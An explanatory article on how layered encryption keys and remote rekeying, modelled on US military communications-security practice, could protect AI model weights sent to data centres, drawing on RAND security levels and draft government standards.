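# Layered encryption keys and remote rekeying for AI model weights sent to data centres

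## Why encrypted model weights need a way to distribute keys

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. An owner who wants to keep them secret can encrypt them for storage and for transport to a data centre, but the hardware there needs a decryption key before it can run the model. Armed forces face a similar problem with radios and cipher equipment in the field, and they solve it with layers of keys, in which long-lived keys protect short-lived ones on their way to distant equipment. Nobody appears to have published a design that applies the whole scheme to AI weights, and how well it would work is an open question, although many of the components already exist.

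### What a thief gains

A model's weights hold the result of its expensive development in one file. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight theft supplied the security levels described below, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the work of gathering data and improving the algorithms.

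A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. Many engineers know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the owner's monitoring or usage limits, and the owner cannot get it back. RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

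### Why the hardware needs the plain numbers

Encryption barely protects a model while it is running, though it protects stored files well. To run a model, an accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip) multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text. Ordinary encryption scrambles the weights, so they must be decrypted before the accelerator can use them.

Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods that compute directly on encrypted numbers, is too slow for the rate at which AI chips must process model weights, because each operation takes far more computation than a plain multiplication. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that accelerators must often reload the model's parameters to produce each output token, which is why manufacturers package very fast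 memory with the chip. If a model has one terabyte of weights and uses all of them for every token, the chips must read twenty terabytes every second to produce twenty tokens a second for a single user.

The weights therefore travel encrypted and run decrypted, and somebody has to supply the key in between. Encryption gives the owner a much smaller secret to guard, but also one that is far easier to smuggle out. Several of RAND's safeguards rely on the size of a model, since terabytes take time to copy and show up on a network. In one example, a server that holds weights can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte takes about 285 years to send, while a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long, takes less than a third of a second. An attacker who already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a stolen backup, needs only the key.

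### The tools for moving a key

**Symmetric encryption** uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, and it is fast enough for a one-terabyte file of model weights. The model owner might encrypt such a file with a random 256-bit number, called the weight key. Anyone who has both the encrypted file and the weight key can recover the model.

**Wrapping** means encrypting one key under another, called a key-encryption key or KEK. Suppose the owner sends the same terabyte-sized model to five sites, each with its own KEK. The owner encrypts the model once and wraps the 32-byte weight key five times, once under each KEK. Every site receives the same large file and a small packet that only its own KEK can open. The military layers repeat this wrapping step.

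Wrapping works only once a site has its KEK, so the site needs another way to get that first key. **Public-key encryption** can provide one. A device generates two linked keys, hands out the public one and keeps the private one. Anything encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the private key. A server in Frankfurt can send its public key over an open line to an owner in California, who uses it to encrypt the weight key and sends back the result. An eavesdropper who records both messages still cannot read the weight key. However, the owner cannot tell from the public key alone whether it came from the Frankfurt server or from an attacker's laptop.

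Before releasing the weight key, the owner can require **attestation**, a signed statement by the hardware of what it is and what software it has loaded. The manufacturer vouches for a signing key in each chip, and the signed statement can include the chip's new public key. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares a short fingerprint of the loaded software with an approved list. If somebody has altered the server's program to copy weights to disk, the fingerprint differs and the owner withholds the weight key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that a signature is just as valid when an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type.

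An approved program still shares its machine with an operating system and the machine's administrators. A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from both. Computing inside a TEE is called confidential computing. DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, gives the example of a hospital that runs an AI vendor's model on patients' scans. The weights are decrypted only inside the TEE, so the hospital's server and its cloud provider have access only to ciphertext.

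The owner keeps the upper keys in a **hardware security module** (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. When a site needs the weight key, the HSM wraps it internally and outputs only the wrapped copy. An intruder who takes over the server connected to the HSM can misuse the HSM while their access lasts, but cannot extract the key-encryption key (KEK).

### Four parties and three places

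A shipment of weights involves a model owner, a data-centre operator who runs the servers, a hardware maker and a customer who uses the model. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want their data to stay private, owners want to protect their weights, and operators fear malicious code from the tenants on their machines. The hardware maker is not one of these three parties, but every attestation depends on its certificates, so a key scheme that spares the owner from trusting the operator requires more trust in the maker.

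When the owner of the weights also operates the data centre, the remaining threats are intruders, suppliers and employees. Weights and keys may still have to travel between sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft links data centres in different places to train a single model, and warn that attackers can target such connections.

In a rented cloud, the operator's administrators control the host server that holds the accelerators, and other tenants may share those accelerators. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation it wanted against state attackers, though it thought a more customised service might.

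Weights are hardest to protect on a customer's premises, because the customer has physical control of the machines and is also the party the owner wants to keep the weights from. Pogorelec reports that AI labs face requests for frontier models from customers who insist on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign" clouds within one country's borders. Once the weights have left, the owner has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest for this situation. It is an open standard that keeps the weights encrypted until attested hardware meets conditions the owner has signed. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". The release is a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran this process on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator, but the public test suite uses synthetic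 evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the accelerator.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to get them. After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacks a system at each level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more for the weights and their keys.

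| Level | Attacker | Measures for weights and keys (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights; no more than 20 people able to copy them |
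| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, with an encryption key that exists only inside the TEE |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in HSM-like devices or on a fully isolated network; no way to recover a lost key |

The attackers at SL4 and SL5 may work for the same agency, but they differ in how much effort they put into an operation. SL4 covers operations that a leading institution can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few that the most capable states prioritise, with teams that tailor their research to a single target. RAND assumes that these attackers have a stock of software flaws unknown to the vendors and may be years ahead of public knowledge. It therefore asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold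 even if all the others fail.

In 2024, RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) out of reach and recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules (HSMs) that could run a model as well as hold keys. Its experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but very little about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed opinion about what might be enough.

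For one SL4 measure, RAND wants the TEE to generate a key that never exists anywhere else. Taken literally, this rules out delivery by an outside authority. A thousand TEEs would each generate a different key, so each would need its own encrypted copy of the model. A distribution scheme can keep part of the protection if each TEE generates a private key that never leaves it, and the owner encrypts a shared weight key under each matching public key. The weight key then exists in many places at once, so this is less strict than RAND's measure.

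### Official guidance in 2026

Governments now tell model owners to protect their weights, but say much less about how to distribute the keys. The most specific advice on keys is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), in which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five English-speaking countries advise organisations to encrypt weights at rest and hold the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) "for later on-demand decryption".

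The later European codes are broader. Under Britain's voluntary code of January 2025, developers should give confidential weights "proportionate protection", according to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Under the European Union's code of July 2025, also voluntary, developers of unreleased models should keep a secure register of every device and location that stores model parameters, and prevent unauthorised access in transport, at rest and in temporary storage, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Whoever issues keys for the weights would need much the same register.

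Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used general security standards were not designed for data centres that train frontier models. One gap it lists is that the standards do not define model weights as critical data.

NIST published its own analysis, Special Publication 800-239, as an initial draft in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and list model theft and insider abuse among the threats. They recommend two technologies relevant to keys, confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, which is a fixed component that verifies software before it runs and protects cryptographic keys. They also say that AI data-centre security lacks established standards. The draft gives no procedure for issuing, renewing or withdrawing a weight key, and it leaves buildings, personnel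 and the wider supply chain to a companion project. Public comment closed on 25 September 2026. Compliance is voluntary for private companies, though the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that government contracts may incorporate the final text, as they have earlier NIST publications.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project, which adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, covers model weights by name but was still in development in October 2026. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from 1 January 2027, Illinois law will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorised access to their weights.

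The owner of a model has to decide how much of it each key can decrypt. A large model runs across many accelerators, each of which holds one part of the weights, called a shard. The owner could give every device a key to the whole model, or give each device a key to only its own shard. Per-shard keys limit the damage from a leak but do not make it harmless. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to confer dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for any given token. When designing a key scheme, the owner therefore has to decide which device may decrypt which part of which model, and when, and what they would lose if one key leaked.

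## How military key layers and remote rekeying work

Communications security, or COMSEC, is the government practice of protecting communications, including handling keys and cipher equipment. For most of the Cold War, American COMSEC depended on paper keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) produced them as cards and punched tape, couriers carried them to ships and bases, and clerks loaded them into cipher machines and destroyed them after use. The armed forces turned to layered keys and remote delivery after this system failed badly.

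### The Walker ring

John Walker, a communications-centre operator and cipher technician in the US Navy, sold keys to the Soviet Union from 1968. According to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1999), a once-secret history written for NSA, when a key for the KW-7, a teleprinter cipher machine, expired, its custodian had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker copied the key cards before destroying them on schedule, so no cards were missing. Every few months, he left the copies at a hidden drop for a Soviet agent. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, Jerry Whitworth, a recruit to his spy ring, continued to supply keys.

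It made little difference that the keys were out of date, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages and read them months later, once they have the key. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, claimed that the Soviets had decrypted over a million messages, though Johnson notes that nobody has confirmed this figure. The ring had operated for 17 years by the time the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. Johnson attributes the scale of the loss to how widely and easily available the keys were.

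### From optional feature to standing order

Over-the-air rekeying (OTAR) means sending a new key to remote cipher equipment over the communications path that the equipment secures. The new key is encrypted under a KEK that both ends already hold. NSA built OTAR into Vinson, a voice encryptor for tactical radios, in the late 1970s so that if an enemy overran a unit and captured its radio, the field commander could quickly change the key in all the other radios. In ordinary use, crews still loaded keys into Vinson by hand.

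The KG-84, a data encryptor that reached communications centres in the mid-1980s, also had an over-the-air rekeying (OTAR) option. The Defense Communications Agency thought so little of the feature that it once ordered technicians to rewire every KG-84 to disable it.

Johnson credits two events with changing this attitude. The first was the invasion of Grenada in 1983. Units arrived with incompatible keys in their Vinson radios, and several times soldiers ashore could not call ships anchored just off the island for air and artillery support. The second was Walker's arrest. In 1988, Vice Admiral Jerry Tuttle, who headed communications on the Joint Staff, learned that NSA was struggling to meet the demand for paper tape while the KG-84's remote rekeying feature went unused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered OTAR for every KG-84 worldwide, and the services completed the change by the early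 1990s. Police radio networks later adopted OTAR and had problems with it too.

A shortage of paper tape and a botched radio plan therefore did as much to advance remote rekeying as espionage did. The services wanted to deliver keys quickly and in quantity, as well as protect them from people like Walker.

### Three kinds of key in a field telephone network

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Detailed COMSEC Procedures* (1998) describe one such system step by step. The procedures are an appendix to the military manual CJCSM 6231.05A, which the website Cryptome transcribed and put online in 2001. They cover a field network with large switches at its centre, some for telephone calls and some for written messages, and secure telephones at its edges. A key generator beside a switch produces random keys, which the switch keeps in a store with 1,024 locations. To move a key by hand, an operator uses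 a fill device, a portable box that plugs into cipher equipment and loads keys into it.

The network has three main kinds of key. Each has its own cryptoperiod, the length of time it is authorised for use.

| Key | What it encrypts | Cryptoperiod | How a new one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-key | The U-keys and X-keys in the switch's store | 3 months | By fill device, at the switch |
| U-key | New X-keys on their way to a telephone | 30 or 90 days | By fill device, at the telephone |
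| X-key | Conversations (it is the traffic key) | 1 week on a direct link | Over the link, encrypted under the U-key |

The Z-key and the U-key are both KEKs. The Z-key protects keys in storage and never leaves the switch's site in normal use, while the U-key protects keys in transit. An owner of model weights would need both kinds of protection, because the weight key must be stored and also sent to each site.

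A U-key has a shorter life if several people share it. On the larger AN/TTC-42 switch, each subscriber has a separate U-key, which lasts 90 days. All the subscribers on a small switchboard may share one U-key, which lasts only 30 days. Both kinds can last longer than an X-key, partly because a U-key encrypts only a short random key each week, while an X-key encrypts hours of speech.

Replacing a U-key takes two people. A technician carries the new key in a fill device to the telephone and calls the switch operator, who loads the same key into that telephone's location in the store. The technician then hangs up, loads the key into the telephone and lifts the handset. A dial tone confirms that both ends have the same key.

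### Changing the Z-key without touching the telephones

The operator replaces the Z-key every three months. This is an example of **rewrapping**, which means decrypting a wrapped key and encrypting it again under a new KEK. The operator loads a new Z-key from the generator into the second register of a fill device whose first register holds the old one. After the operator enters a command and loads the new key into the switch, the switch decrypts each stored U-key and X-key with the old Z-key, encrypts it with the new one, and writes it back to the same location. A light flashes for 20 seconds, and the display clears if the operation has succeeded.

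The U-keys and X-keys stay the same, so nobody has to visit a telephone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised operators to keep the old Z-key until the new one had loaded, and then to zeroize the old key, which means erasing it so that nobody can recover it. The operator checks that the register is empty and records the erasure in a log.

If a switch loses its Z-key, by contrast, all the keys in its store become unusable, and the crew has to generate a new set and reload cipher equipment by hand. The Joint Chiefs therefore suggested fitting a new battery in the fill device that held the Z-key, or keeping a paper copy. They did not allow a crew to keep a Z-key at the switch where it had been used, but if operations required a spare, the crew could lock up a fill device containing the original key in a separate place nearby.

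Rewrapping the store under a new Z-key does not protect copies made earlier. Suppose a spy copied the encrypted store in January and obtained January's Z-key in June. The spy could decrypt the January copy, and any U-key or X-key in it that was still in use would open current traffic. To shut out the spy, the network would also have to replace those U-keys and X-keys.

### Shipping a loaded switch at a lower classification

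The Z-key also made a switch easier to transport. A crew might load a message switch with keys before deployment so it could start work on arrival. The loaded switch then took on the classification of the messages it would protect, which could be TOP SECRET, and needed guarding at that level throughout the journey.

As an alternative, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed the crew to load the store and then zeroize the Z-key inside the switch. The encrypted U-keys and X-keys remained in the store, but nothing in the switch could decrypt them. If the crew also removed the key generator and the fill device containing the Z-key and sent them separately, the switch could travel as CONFIDENTIAL, two levels below TOP SECRET. The generator and the fill device still needed TOP SECRET protection.

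To decrypt anything, a thief would need both the switch, which holds only ciphertext, and the fill device, which holds the key. The Joint Chiefs gave no reason for removing the generator as well, but one plausible reason is that anyone who tampered with it in transit might be able to predict the keys it produced later.

This is probably the closest military precedent for sending encrypted weights to a data centre. The bulky object can travel under modest protection because a small object, guarded much more strictly, is sent by another route. The crew also had to protect the generator, which suggests that an owner should protect the equipment that makes weight keys as well as the keys.

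### One remote rekey, step by step

Two secure telephones can also work as a pair over a direct link, without a switch between them. One end controls the keys. At that end, the operator has a KYX-15, a fill device with 16 registers, which contains the coming weeks' X-keys and the U-key of the distant telephone. The distant telephone already holds the same U-key and the current X-key. At the end of the week, the operators change the X-key as follows:

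1. They set up a call under the current X-key and stay on the line.
2. The controlling operator plugs the KYX-15 into the telephone, sets it to its rekeying mode and switches on two registers, one with the new X-key and one with the U-key.
3. The operator presses a button. The new X-key crosses the link encrypted under the U-key, and the distant telephone decrypts and installs it.
4. The operators speak to each other again, this time under the new X-key. If they can still hear each other, the rekey has worked.
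5. The controlling operator hangs up. This erases the new X-key from the controlling telephone, though not from the distant one, so the operator loads it again by hand. Two half-second tones mean that the telephone has accepted the key, and a ten-second tone means that the key is corrupt.
6. The controlling operator calls the distant end once more to check the link. The operators then zeroize the old X-key wherever it remains in a fill device.

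The voice check in step 4 directly tests whether the two ends share a key. It also lets the operators recognise each other's voices, which gives some assurance about who received the key. For a server in a data centre, attestation would have to provide that assurance instead.

Both ends also keep a fallback, the X-sync key. If the distant telephone loses its keys or fails to synchronise, the operators load the current U-key and the X-sync key by hand and call each other. They then rekey immediately to the current X-key. The X-sync key stays the same for the whole mission, so using it only to restore the link is sensible.

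### Counting the keys for a long mission

For a mission of up to 12 weeks, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated as roughly 90 days, the controlling end needs 12 weekly X-keys, three monthly U-keys and one X-sync key. These 16 keys fill every register of the KYX-15. The distant end needs only the U-keys and the X-sync key, and these four keys fit in a smaller fill device, the KYK-13.

The distant unit takes all three U-keys with it at the start because policy prohibited sending rekeying keys electronically. At the end of each month, operators at both ends load the next U-key by hand. The unit doesn't need a courier during the mission, but it has to guard keys it won't use for two months.

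The Joint Chiefs also described an alternative to remote rekeying for missions of up to 30 days, in which both ends carry the same set of X-keys from the start. Anyone who stole the distant fill device would then get several weeks of traffic keys at once. With remote rekeying, the controlling end holds the future X-keys until the network needs them.

Remote rekeying saves more labour on larger networks. Suppose a switch serves 100 telephones for 12 weeks and changes their X-key every week. Without remote rekeying, technicians would have to load 1,200 X-keys by hand. With U-keys that last 90 days, they load only a U-key and a first X-key into each telephone, or 200 keys in total, and the switch sends the later X-keys.

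### Rekeying many devices at once

The US Army's battlefield telephone network, Mobile Subscriber Equipment (MSE), automated much of this work. Couriers delivered the first keys, according to *Communications Security Operations*, an appendix to an Army field manual. After that, the switches sent X-keys to the telephones, encrypted with the telephones' U-keys, without the users noticing. An MSE switch stored 512 keys, half of them active and half in reserve.

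The reserve locations let the network deliver a key before putting it into use. In the MSE procedure that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out, a control centre first has its primary switch generate a new bulk-transfer key, a KEK for sending keys between switches. Staff distribute this KEK by hand, and every switch stores it in reserve. On the centre's order, the switches activate the KEK and report back. The primary switch can then use it to send the other system keys electronically.

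Once the switches have received a new X-key, the centre sets a date and time for the change. Each switch then activates the key, automatically rekeys every telephone connected to it, and reports when it has finished. A telephone that was disconnected throughout the change no longer has a valid X-key. Its user has to load a separate re-entry key before the switch will send the new X-key.

Rekeying Vinson radios was more manual. The controlling operator called the stations in a fixed order, told everyone to select the KEK, and sent the new traffic key while each receiving operator listened for beeps. The controller then switched to the new key and called the stations again. Any operator who heard nothing for five minutes went back to the KEK and waited. Both procedures include a way for a station that misses the change to return.

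### US Army practice in 2020

In 2020, the U.S. Army still used layered keys but had changed how people handled them. *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) describes a **transfer KEK**, which encrypts other keys while they move from a key-management workstation to a fill device, or between fill devices. A transfer KEK has the same classification as the keys it encrypts, since anyone who has it can decrypt them. It usually lasts a year in a small network. It lasts three months in an extensive network, or where the encrypted keys travel by something other than a secure telephone or similar approved device.

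The most important change was in how the Army handles unencrypted keys, which it calls "red". In 1998, operators could copy keys from one KYK-13 to another by connecting the two and pressing a button. By 2020, keys left the Army's key processor encrypted, and staff could output a red key only for a mission-critical need. Where possible, a key was to stay encrypted until it reached the equipment that would use it. A clerk in Walker's position who handled only encrypted keys would have no readable keys to copy unless he could also get the transfer KEK.

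The Army took further precautions with keys that were already wrapped. Units could receive them by e-mail over SIPRNET, the military's network for SECRET information, but the Army advised against sending them over unclassified or multinational networks. It also warned that the files stay in the recipient's mailbox and on the workstation, and told units to have detailed procedures for destroying them. A commercial owner of model weights, by contrast, might treat a wrapped weight key as safe to send over the public internet.

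Destruction rules had tightened too. Staff had to destroy red copies of a key within 12 hours of its replacement, while Walker had 72 hours. A shorter deadline would not have stopped Walker, who needed only enough time to copy a card. The requirement that two cleared people be present throughout the destruction is more relevant to his case.

TOP SECRET keys required **two-person integrity** at every stage. At least two authorised people had to be present, each able to notice if the other did something wrong, and nobody could be alone in a room with the keys. Commanders could relax the rule in combat. A corrupt insider poses the greatest risk at the authority that issues the keys, where one person could access many of them.

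When a key leaks, an official called the controlling authority notifies everyone who shares it, normally orders an early change to an uncompromised key, and may also order a review of the messages encrypted with the leaked key. But a remote unit that cannot receive the replacement loses contact with the network, so the commander may exclude that unit, suspend the network, or extend the life of another key that is still safe. If no replacement is available, or if a change might harm operations, the commander may even keep using the compromised key, because the Army accepted that losing communications in the field can be worse than letting an enemy listen.

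### What an attacker gains from a captured KEK

Layering limits how much an attacker can decrypt with a stolen traffic key. On the direct link described above, one X-key decrypts one week of conversation between two telephones. A stolen U-key can expose much more if the attacker has also recorded the rekey messages.

Write *E*<sub>U</sub>(*X*) for the new traffic key *X* encrypted under the KEK *U*. During the first month of a mission, an eavesdropper records four rekey messages:

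*E*<sub>U</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>), *E*<sub>U</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>), *E*<sub>U</sub>(*X*<sub>3</sub>), *E*<sub>U</sub>(*X*<sub>4</sub>)

The eavesdropper also records the conversations encrypted under each X-key, but at first cannot decrypt any of the recordings. If the eavesdropper later obtains *U*, they can decrypt the four rekey messages to recover *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>4</sub>, then use those keys to decrypt the conversations. Zeroizing each X-key on time does not prevent this, because the recordings still contain an encrypted copy of it.

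If an enemy captures the distant unit's KYK-13 in week 6 of a 12-week mission, they will find no weekly X-keys in it. But they will find the U-keys for the second and third months, and the first month's U-key if nobody has erased it. With the second U-key, they can decrypt the recorded rekey messages for weeks 5 and 6, and then the conversations from those weeks. If nobody notices the loss, they can use the same U-key to read the conversations in weeks 7 and 8 as they happen, and the third to read those in weeks 9 to 12. With the first U-key, they can also read weeks 1 to 4, so a fill device holding four keys would expose the whole mission.

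This example assumes that only the U-key protects the rekey message, as in Vinson, where both ends switched to the KEK for the transfer. If the telephones also encrypted the message under the current X-key, the enemy would need an unbroken series of recordings, starting with a call under the X-sync key, to recover the earlier weeks. The captured device also contains the X-sync key.

A system has **forward secrecy** if the theft of a long-lived key does not expose traffic from before the theft. Delivering keys wrapped under a long-lived KEK does not provide this. Erasing old KEKs gives partial protection, because once every copy of a U-key is gone, the rekey messages it encrypted can no longer be decrypted. The U.S. Army relied on the same fact when it told users that they could destroy an encrypted key by zeroizing all copies of its KEK. The possible damage from a theft therefore depends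 on how long the KEK stays in use. A transfer KEK stolen near the end of its year could decrypt almost a year of recorded key deliveries.

A practice that the Army had introduced by 2020 could extend the damage further. In 1998, somebody had to load each new U-key by hand, so a stolen U-key didn't help an attacker obtain the next one. Under the 2020 practice, a remote unit that holds two fill devices, with transfer KEKs that expire on different dates, can receive a replacement KEK over the air, which saves a courier's journey. Presumably the KEK that is still valid protects the new one. An attacker who had stolen one transfer KEK and recorded every delivery under it could then decrypt its successor, and use that to decrypt the next. This would continue until somebody delivered a KEK by another route, such as by courier.

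Public-key methods can shorten this exposure. When the Army sends keys between its own key-management accounts, it encrypts them with the recipient's public key, using credentials that last one month. If the recipient erases each expired private key, someone who later steals the current one can decrypt no more than about a month of deliveries.

Full forward secrecy requires a fresh secret for every session. In an ephemeral Diffie–Hellman exchange, each end generates a temporary private number and sends the other a public value calculated from it. Each end then combines its own private number with the other's public value to produce the same session key, and erases the private number afterwards. The long-lived keys only prove each end's identity, so someone who steals them later cannot reconstruct the session key. If an owner sent a weight key to a data centre through such a session, someone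 who recorded the delivery and later stole the site's long-lived keys could not decrypt the recording. However, a thief could still steal the weight key directly from the site.

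## What a leaked key costs when the protected file does not change

Regularly changing the keys on a military link limits the damage from a stolen key, partly because the traffic changes too. If the key changes every week, a thief who steals one key can read only that week's messages. A finished model's weights stay the same until the owner retrains or retires it, so a key that opens the file on any one day gives a thief the whole model.

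### Exposure under a traffic key and under a weight key

Suppose two telephones exchange data at a rate *r* and keep each traffic key for a time *T*. Someone who has recorded the link and then obtains one key can decrypt about

*r* × *T*

of data. On a link that runs without a break at 16 kilobits a second, a weekly key exposes about 1.2 gigabytes. If the operators change the key every day, one key exposes about 170 megabytes. They can make the loss as small as they like, as long as they are willing to do the rekeying.

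For a model whose weights *W* fill a file of size *S*, the exposure is *S*, however short the cryptoperiod. Suppose the owner re-encrypts the file every month, which means encrypting the data again under a new weight key. After three months the owner has produced three ciphertexts:

*E*<sub>K1</sub>(*W*), *E*<sub>K2</sub>(*W*), *E*<sub>K3</sub>(*W*)

The three files look unrelated, and the first key cannot decrypt the second or third. But a thief with the first key and the first file already has *W* and doesn't need the others.

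Changing keys frequently may even add risk. If, for illustration, each monthly key has a 1% chance of leaking together with the data it encrypts, a military network should expect to lose about 1% of its traffic over a year, while the owner of the weights has an 11% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) of losing the whole model. If an intruder is equally likely to break in on any day, a single key kept all year would be about as dangerous as the twelve. If the risk comes from the deliveries, each of which gives somebody a chance to copy a key, twelve deliveries carry more risk than one.

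The owner also cannot cancel a leaked weight key the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The bank's computer checks the card at every purchase and can refuse it, but a thief can decrypt the file on their own machine without anyone else's approval.

The loss shrinks somewhat as the model ages, because a competitor gains less from a two-year-old model than from a new one. But if the owner mainly worries that the model could help somebody build a weapon, that danger may last much longer than the commercial advantage.

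### Which part the thief has

A thief needs both the weight key and a file encrypted with it to read the weights. The owner can respond to a theft by rewrapping the weight key, re-encrypting the weights, or deleting old ciphertext. Which of these helps depends on what the thief has.

| The thief has | Rewrapping under a new KEK | Re-encryption under a new weight key | Deleting the old ciphertext |
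|---|---|---|---|
| A KEK alone | Enough, if no old wrapped key survives | Needed only if an old wrapped key may have escaped | A useful precaution |
| A KEK and the wrapped weight key | Too late for this weight key | Helps, if the owner also deletes the old ciphertext | Essential |
| The weight key alone | No help | Helps, if the owner also deletes the old ciphertext | Essential |
| The weight key and the ciphertext | No help | No help against this thief | No help against this thief |
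| The ciphertext alone | No help by itself | Helps, if the owner also destroys the old weight key | No effect on the stolen copy |

A stolen KEK is useless until the thief finds a key wrapped under it. Rewrapping the weight key under a new KEK takes little compute, but the owner then has to destroy every packet wrapped under the old KEK, including those in backups. If someone recorded a packet as it crossed a network, the owner cannot destroy that copy and should treat the weight key as stolen.

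A thief who has both the KEK and the wrapped weight key can unwrap the weight key at once, so rewrapping it comes too late. The owner needs a new weight key and must deliver it under a KEK that the thief doesn't have.

If the weight key has leaked but the encrypted file has not, the owner can still protect the model by re-encrypting it under a new key and deleting every copy of the old file. Re-encryption has to come first so that the owner has a usable replacement. The leaked key opens any old copy that remains, including a forgotten backup. A server that encrypts two gigabytes a second needs a little over eight minutes for a terabyte. Finding all the old copies, on backup tapes, retired disks and machines at other sites, may take far longer, and the thief may find one first.

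Once a thief has both the weight key and the ciphertext, the owner cannot undo the theft. Re-encrypting the weights and deleting the old ciphertext may still stop a second thief, for example if the key has appeared on a public forum but only one thief has the ciphertext.

The owner has a better chance of protecting the weights if the thief took only the ciphertext. They cannot delete the stolen copy, but they can destroy its key. To do this, the owner re-encrypts the weights under a new key, then zeroizes the old weight key and every KEK that could unwrap an old copy of that key. The stolen file then stays unreadable, as long as nobody had already taken the old key and nobody breaks the cipher.

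An owner may not know which of these cases applies, because a thief who copies a key or a file, as Walker did, leaves the original in place. After a weight key leaks, the owner therefore has to work out whether a terabyte of data could have left the building unnoticed.

### A terabyte through a narrow line

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit key. Suppose a device on the data centre's outgoing line lets through no more than one megabit a second. The time each takes to leave is its size divided by the rate:

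| | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8,000,000,000,000 bits | About 93 days |
| Weight key | 256 bits | About a quarter of a millisecond |

The owner has a reasonable chance of noticing a line that stays full for 93 days, but nobody will notice one that is full for a quarter of a millisecond. For the key to take 93 days to send as well, the device would have to let through only one bit every 8.7 hours, which would make the line useless for anything else.

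*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that compressed weights take less time to send, so 93 days is an upper estimate for a thief who can read the weights. A thief who takes the ciphertext cannot save time this way, because well-encrypted data looks random and does not compress.

A bandwidth cap therefore protects the weights only while the encrypted file also stays behind it. If a thief can get that file from a backup elsewhere, only the key has to get out, and it doesn't have to go over the network, because a 256-bit key is 64 characters in hexadecimal and fits on a slip of paper.

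### The cap in the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a cap of this kind one of its main defences. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five levels by 2028 or 2029. The draft places the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site and contain every machine that needs direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft.

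The draft leaves the limit to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. It also assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, which is more likely to be true inside a laboratory than in a public service. If a token takes up four bytes, one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. A service that produces a million tokens a second would need 32 megabits a second, and the weights could leave at that rate in less than three days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. If the output is still too large, they say, the organisation needs other controls.

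The cap also restricts the owner. Sending the terabyte from one site to another at one megabit a second would take the same 93 days, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the limit has to go on encrypted physical media, such as a disk drive, with "appropriate physical safeguards". Each time the owner supplies a second site, a complete ciphertext therefore leaves the enclave by road or air, where the cap does not protect it. A thief who copies the drive on the way can decrypt the copy after obtaining the 32-byte key from either site.

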